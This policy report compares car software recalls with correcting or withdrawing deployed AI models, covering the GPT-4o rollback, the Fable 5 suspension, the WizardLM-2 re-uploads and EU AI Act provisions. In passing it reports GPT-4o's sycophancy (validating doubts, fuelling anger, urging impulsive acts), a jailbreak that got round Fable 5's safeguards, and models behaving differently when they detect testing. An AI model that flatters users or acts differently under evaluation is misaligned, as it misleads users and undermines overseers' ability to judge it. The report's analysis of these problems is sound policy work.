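Releasing an update in stages protects the cars in later groups only if the fault shows up in the first group. Tesla had 81 warranty claims that might relate to the blank cameras, about one for every 2,460 affected cars. At that rate, a first group of 2,000 cars would have had only a 56% chance of producing a claim, and a single claim is easy to dismiss. Tesla's engineers found the pattern by looking at data from the cars, which is a more sensitive method than waiting for owners to complain if someone knows what to look for.

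The makeup of the first group matters as much as its size. Only cars with computer 4.0 had the camera fault, so a test group of mostly older cars could have missed it. Tesla had reason to be careful with this hardware because in April 2023 it had recalled Model X cars with the same computer after finding that a weak camera signal could blank the rearview image, according to *NHTSA Recall #23V244000*.

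Rollback, which returns cars to earlier software, works well when the earlier version was sound. Tesla could withdraw beta 10.3 within a day because 10.2 was available. Volvo and Polestar had no good version to go back to because the cameras had been failing for years, so they needed months to write new software. Keeping a fallback copy of the old software on the car doesn't solve this problem. The car switches back if the new software fails to start or fails its own tests, but a Tesla with a blank camera had started normally.

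Combining changes in one release makes rollback harder. Returning the affected cars to the version before 2023.44.30 would have removed the Autopilot remedy and, in some Model S and X cars, the door lockout. Tesla instead reversed only the driver change in a new release, which kept the remedies. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by releasing safety remedies separately, but owners would have more updates to install.

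Manufacturers could also detect remedies that do not work by monitoring cars after an update's release. A Volvo or Polestar with the camera fault displays a message, which the car could log. The manufacturer could then compare messages per 1,000 uses of reverse gear before and after the update, and would probably know within weeks whether the remedy had worked. The recall filings do not include these figures, and NHTSA's quarterly form has no field for them.

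### Fast repairs and fast-spreading faults

Over-the-air updates can repair cars quickly, but they can also spread a faulty repair quickly. A dealer campaign takes months, so people tend to discover a bad part or bad software before most cars have received it. An over-the-air update can reach most of a fleet before anyone notices a pattern in the first complaints.

A manufacturer deciding whether to hold back most of its cars while it tests an update on a few can compare two risks. Assuming that the trial would reveal a new fault, and that the fault would otherwise last about as long as the trial, holding back prevents more harm than it causes if:

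**chance of a new fault × daily harm from the new fault > daily harm that the update would remove**

If an update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault, that fault would have to be more than 20 times as harmful as the one being repaired to justify delaying the update for a trial. So a remedy for a defect that is killing people should usually go out quickly, while a correction to the size of a warning light can wait. If the new fault cannot be reversed over the air, cars may be out of use for weeks until a technician repairs them, so even a small chance of disabling many cars justifies a trial.

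The December 2023 Tesla release is a rough example. Before the Autopilot recall, NHTSA was counting about 18 relevant crashes a month, or four a week. If the remedy halved them, which the evidence supports only weakly, each week of delay across the whole fleet would have meant about two more crashes. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the camera fault. On those figures, Tesla was right to release the update quickly, even with the fault. If the remedy prevented almost no crashes, releasing it quickly had little benefit, and a longer trial on cars with the new computer would have been better.

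## Reaching every deployed copy of an AI system

AI developers also have to correct products they have already released. A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, and every exact copy has the same faults. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and let people use the model over a network (a hosted model). It can also install the model on a customer's devices or servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model).

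The history of vehicle recalls suggests five questions about a fault in any of these:

1. Does the developer know where the copies are? Carmakers lose track of many owners when cars are sold.
2. Can it send a fix? A car with no modem can't receive one, and software can't replace an air bag.
3. Can it make the fix take effect? Most car owners are free to ignore a recall.
4. Can it confirm installation? Cars can report their software version, but NHTSA can't check manufacturers' counts.
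5. Can it show that the fault is gone? Nobody has shown this for Tesla's Autopilot remedy, which reached 98.8% of the cars.

| Question | Hosted model | Model on a customer's machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where the copies are | Yes | Usually, from its contracts or sales | No |
| Can send a fix | Yes | Yes, if the machine is connected | It can only publish one |
| Can make it take effect | Yes | Depends on the contract and the software | No |
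| Can confirm installation | Yes | Only if the machine reports back | No |
| Can show the fault is gone | Only by testing | Only by testing | Only in the new version |

The middle column is the least certain, because there is little public evidence about it.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

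By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own data that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the model. On Monday, it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users were back on the old version and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

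ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT‑4o, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI replaced it for all of them about two days after recognizing the problem, and users didn't have to do anything. Tesla's hood recall, one of the fastest over-the-air campaigns, had reached 89.9% of the affected cars eight days after Tesla began notifying owners.

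OpenAI had less evidence about the fault itself. Its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The rollback removed whatever sycophancy the update had added, but the earlier version may have been somewhat sycophantic too. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users first, as a carmaker does in a staged release. The trial didn't catch the fault because the users liked the new version. OpenAI measured their reactions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate flattery well. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial results instead. A trial of any size would have had the same problem, because flattery raised the scores OpenAI used to judge the update.

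Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models through an API (a programming interface) can usually choose a dated version, which stays the same when ChatGPT changes. This protects them from a bad update, but a fault in the dated version remains until the business switches versions or OpenAI retires it. A provider that hosts its own model can correct every copy at once, but it may have commercial reasons not to.

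### The suspension of Fable 5

A faster withdrawal followed in June 2026, this time on a government's orders. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

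Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, recorded how long this took by running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the model stopped working for him at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours later. He then got an error message with instructions to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Other users may have lost access earlier or later.

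Anthropic could reach every copy of the model, but it did not know enough about its users to apply the order only to those the order covered. Carmakers, by contrast, know exactly which cars to repair but often can't reach them.

A set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, after the government lifted the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks dangerous ones. The company reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in question more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

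### Models on customers' own machines

Some customers want to run a model on their own equipment because their data must stay on the premises or their internet connection is unreliable, and either condition can keep a fix from reaching them. A hospital can protect its patients' data by running a model on a server with no outside connection, but the developer then can't send the server an update or learn which version it is running.

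There seem to be no published figures on how quickly such customers install new versions of a model. The literature makes only the general point that developers who host their models can fix every user's copy at once, while other developers can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt their updates, but it does not estimate how many do.

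Cars are probably the closest comparison to deployed AI systems for which recall completion has been measured, since each car runs the manufacturer's software on hardware that someone else owns. Tesla's over-the-air recalls reach about 99% of cars, which shows what is possible when one company makes the whole product, can identify every unit and controls the data link. A phone maker that includes a model in its operating system might do nearly as well, but a company that licenses a model to businesses for use on their own servers probably would not.

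Business customers also have a good reason to delay updates. Retraining a model to correct one behavior can change how it answers unrelated questions, whereas new software for a rearview camera should change only the camera. A bank that has tested its customer-service product with one version of a model will want to test it again before switching to another.

Cloud companies that run a developer's model for their own customers are a partial exception, because the developer has only a few partners to deal with. The developer still depends on those partners' systems, though. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it announced a date for its own services but promised only to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

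### WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

Microsoft's attempt to withdraw an open-weight model in April 2024 failed within hours. Its researchers released WizardLM-2, then deleted it because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

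Companies that run open models for paying customers kept copies too. OctoAI began offering WizardLM-2 almost as soon as it came out, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned." After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI published its own toxicity results, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*. A customer who had read about the withdrawal might not have recognized the model under OctoAI's name for it. Another host, Featherless, still listed it in May 2026 (Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024)).

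Copies of WizardLM 2 are still circulating more than two years after Microsoft deleted the original. One re-upload of the largest version had 9,808 downloads in a month, according to a July 2026 copy of the Hugging Face page *WizardLM 2 8x22B*. One person or automated system can download a model many times, so this is not a count of users. It also excludes every other re-upload and every copy shared privately. The page lists the model under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows redistribution, so the people sharing these copies may be within their rights.

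Microsoft had not shown that WizardLM-2 was safe, and by skipping the test it lost the chance to act on whatever the test might have found. The skipped test does not prove that the model was dangerous.

On September 5, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had found people using its speech-generation model, VibeVoice, in ways it had not intended, and disabled the project's online repository. The model can generate up to 45 minutes of speech at a time with as many as four speakers. In December, Microsoft was offering a different version that generates speech in real time. It supplied the voices in an embedded format, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team.

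That restriction applies only to users of the newer version. In August 2026, anyone could still get the earlier, larger model, as Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* shows. This is like a carmaker fixing a defect in next year's model but not in the cars already on the road.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o update with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, but it could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b, because it had distributed that model as a download and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

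### What EU law means by a recall

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. It defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. By these definitions, deleting WizardLM-2 from a download site resembles a withdrawal, while the return to the earlier GPT-4o was closer to a recall because it disabled the faulty version.

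Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, whether or not it succeeds. A developer that asked everyone who had downloaded a model to delete it would arguably have attempted a recall even if nobody complied. The definition of a recall also covers only systems made available to "deployers," a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it may not cover a copy on a hobbyist's computer.

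Under Article 20, providers of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, have a duty of corrective action similar to a US carmaker's duty to act on a defect it has found. Once the rules for these systems take effect, a provider with reason to think its system does not comply with them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The duty does not cover a general-purpose model like GPT-4o unless someone builds it into a high-risk system.

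Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the European Commission has a separate power to request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *Article 93* came into force on August 2, 2026.

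Such a settlement would look much like Tesla's Autopilot recall, in which the manufacturer designed the remedy after talks with the regulator. It might also have the same weakness if the Commission closed the matter without evidence that the measures worked, since binding commitments help only if someone later checks the results.

Article 93 refers to recalling a model, but the Act defines recall only for an AI system. The difference matters little for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off. The provider of an open-weight model can withdraw it by deleting its own download page, but cannot retrieve or disable copies that others have already downloaded. The Commission would have to decide how much effort by the provider is enough. None of these articles requires anything like the quarterly completion reports that US carmakers file.

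### How to recall downloaded weights

A developer recalling an open-weight model would probably start with the places where many people get or use it. It could delete its own copy, ask download sites to remove re-uploads and ask commercial hosts to stop running the model. It could also publish a corrected version with a notice explaining the fault.

Working through commercial hosts might reach a good share of ordinary users of large models. The largest version of WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, as in the compressed form that Featherless runs, it needs about 141 gigabytes of memory, more than most personal computers have. Many people who want to use it therefore need a commercial host, and there are far fewer hosts than users. Small models can run on a laptop without a host.

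A download site would also need to recognize copies that people have renamed or modified. A hash like the one a carmaker uses to check a software package would identify only exact copies. Casper and colleagues describe other methods that can help. Developers can plant distinctive behavior or patterns in the weights before release, and researchers can reconstruct a family tree of related models by comparing their weights. These methods work only on copies that someone can examine. Hugging Face already struggles to find and remove models that break its content rules, and thousands of text models online are versions altered specifically to disable safeguards.

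OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o was a new system prompt, and Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 was a classifier. Both work outside the model's weights, so a person running a model on their own computer could leave out the prompt or turn off the classifier. A fix for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights, and users have to choose to download the new version. The best incentive may be to make that version better in other ways as well.

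### Proposals for correcting models after release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, wrote an early plan for AI developers that discover a danger after release. They propose five kinds of measure:

- **Restrictions on users:** block certain people, or allow only approved ones.
- **Limits on frequency:** cap how many requests a user can send or how many applications can use the model.
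- **Restrictions on capability:** filter outputs, or stop users from retraining the model.
- **Restrictions on use:** forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web.
- **Shutdown:** take the model off the market, or power down the computers that run it.

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company finds that people are using its model to run a political destabilization campaign. It limits how many requests users can send each hour but exempts emergency services and energy companies it has approved in advance. This reduces the harm without cutting off customers for whom losing the model would be dangerous.

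The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Much of the work comes before anything goes wrong, when the developer decides what would trigger a correction, who has authority to order it and what customers should use instead. The paper also recommends that contracts allow developers to restrict a model, so that customers aren't surprised.

The suspension of Fable 5 followed several parts of this plan. Anthropic shut down access, told customers which model to use instead and added a filter before restoring service. Government researchers tested the new safeguards. The government had asked for a restriction on certain users, and this was the one measure that failed, because it depends on knowing who the users are.

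O'Brien and colleagues also explain that a company might hesitate to withdraw a model used in thousands of products because doing so could break those products and drive customers to competitors. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to depend on either. Carmakers have less reason to fear losing customers over a recall because owners can't easily switch brands and every manufacturer in the country is subject to the same rules.

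The paper excludes models whose weights are public from its plan, because most of the plan's restrictions would be unenforceable. It mainly recommends that developers of the most advanced models keep control of access. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later placed these corrections within a wider system of defenses supported by continuous logging and monitoring, which again depends on the developer being able to see how people use the model.

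More recent proposals focus on what to do before the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach in which developers decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the context. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would bar open-weight release for its third tier, the most advanced systems, and leave the lower tiers open. The argument is that once someone downloads a model, the developer can no longer monitor use of that copy, revoke access to it or update its safeguards.

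*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights, should release a yellow one in stages or to approved users, and should withhold a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the framework relies on the rest of society to respond, because the release can't be reversed. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in continuing to release them.

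Developers can also try to build the remedy into a model's weights in advance, for example by removing dangerous material, such as information on biological weapons, from its training text. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defenses available, because a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. But the model can still use such information if someone supplies it, for example in a scientific paper. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has not always worked, and that even an attack requiring thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

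A developer could also release only part of a model and keep the remaining weights on its own server, so that nobody can run the model without connecting to that server. The developer could then still withdraw the model, but this setup slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing weights. Encryption that lets users run a model without reading its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and WizardLM-2 is thousands of times larger.

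### How far the comparison with cars holds

Copies of a model share faults, as cars with the same software do. A request that produces dangerous instructions from one copy will often do so from every other copy, much as two Waymo robotaxis made the same rare mistake. In both cases, a fix can reach every unit and still not work. Hosted models are most like robotaxis because the company controls every copy, so the remaining question is how well the fix works.

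The developer of an open-weight model can't calculate a completion rate, because it doesn't know how many copies people have made, deleted or updated. Every car has a VIN, and states register most cars in use, but nobody registers copies of a model, and making another costs almost nothing. Compulsory repair, which raised Australia's Takata completion rate to 99.9%, depended on a registration system that has no equivalent for model files.

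Old cars are eventually scrapped along with their defects, but model files don't wear out. People may stop using an old model when a better one appears, which reduces the danger over time. However, someone who wants the old model's particular fault can keep a copy indefinitely.

Most car owners don't rewrite the software that controls their brakes, but modification is one of the main reasons people download open-weight AI models. Users often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples from their own field, which can unintentionally weaken its safeguards, according to Tse and colleagues. A developer that releases a corrected version therefore can't assume that the correction will survive in the products people build from it. Anyone who has already fine-tuned the faulty version would also have to repeat that work on the new one, which is another reason not to update.

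It is also hard to verify that retraining has removed a fault. An engineer can inspect a new air bag inflator and confirm that the old propellant is gone, but retraining a model often changes its behavior without removing the underlying ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that a little more training can bring a hidden capability back. A corrected model might pass every test at release and regain the fault after a user retrains it.

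Testing has statistical limits too. A model that gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 independent test requests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000), at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million similar requests a week would produce 10,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, and Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

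The most important difference is who refuses the fix. Owners who ignore a recall usually have nothing to gain from a defective air bag. If the fault in a model is that it helps people commit crimes, the people who most want to commit them will keep the old version. Multiplying reach by effectiveness, as for a car recall, would therefore overstate how much misuse a fix prevents. A better estimate is:

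**share of harm prevented = share of harm that comes from updated copies × effectiveness**

Suppose 99% of copies receive a perfect fix, but half of all misuse comes from the other 1%. Then the fix prevents at most 50% of the harm, and less if users who accepted the update go back to the old version. The comparison with cars works much better for accidental faults, such as wrong medical advice, because most users want those corrected.

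### The case for open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to recall it. But independent researchers can then examine the model directly, which they can't do with a hosted one, and find faults that the developer missed. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed outside safety research on a system close to the most advanced. Car owners' complaints have similarly exposed failed recall remedies that did not appear in the manufacturers' own reports.

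Open weights also let hospitals and other organizations keep sensitive data on their own equipment, let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and reduce dependence on a few providers. Security teams can run an open model on their own systems without waiting for a provider's permission. Tse and colleagues argue that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing the weights. They say developers should measure that risk against what people can already do with existing tools, so a model that offers nothing new adds little risk.

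The ability to recall a model also has drawbacks. The order that led to the suspension of Fable 5 cut off every user for more than two weeks, including those using it to defend computer systems. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could do what the jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. The company has an interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the suspension did little for security. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model this way, which would have been an advantage in this case but a serious problem if the danger had been real.

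The case for openness is weakest for the most capable models, because a single serious misuse could do great harm. It is stronger for models well below that level, which include most open-weight models. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so capabilities that only hosted models have today may soon be available in downloadable models.

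Staged release offers a partial compromise. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could correct or withdraw every copy. Any fault that appeared later would remain in the published weights permanently. A longer hosted period would let the company correct more faults, but everyone else would have to wait longer for the weights.
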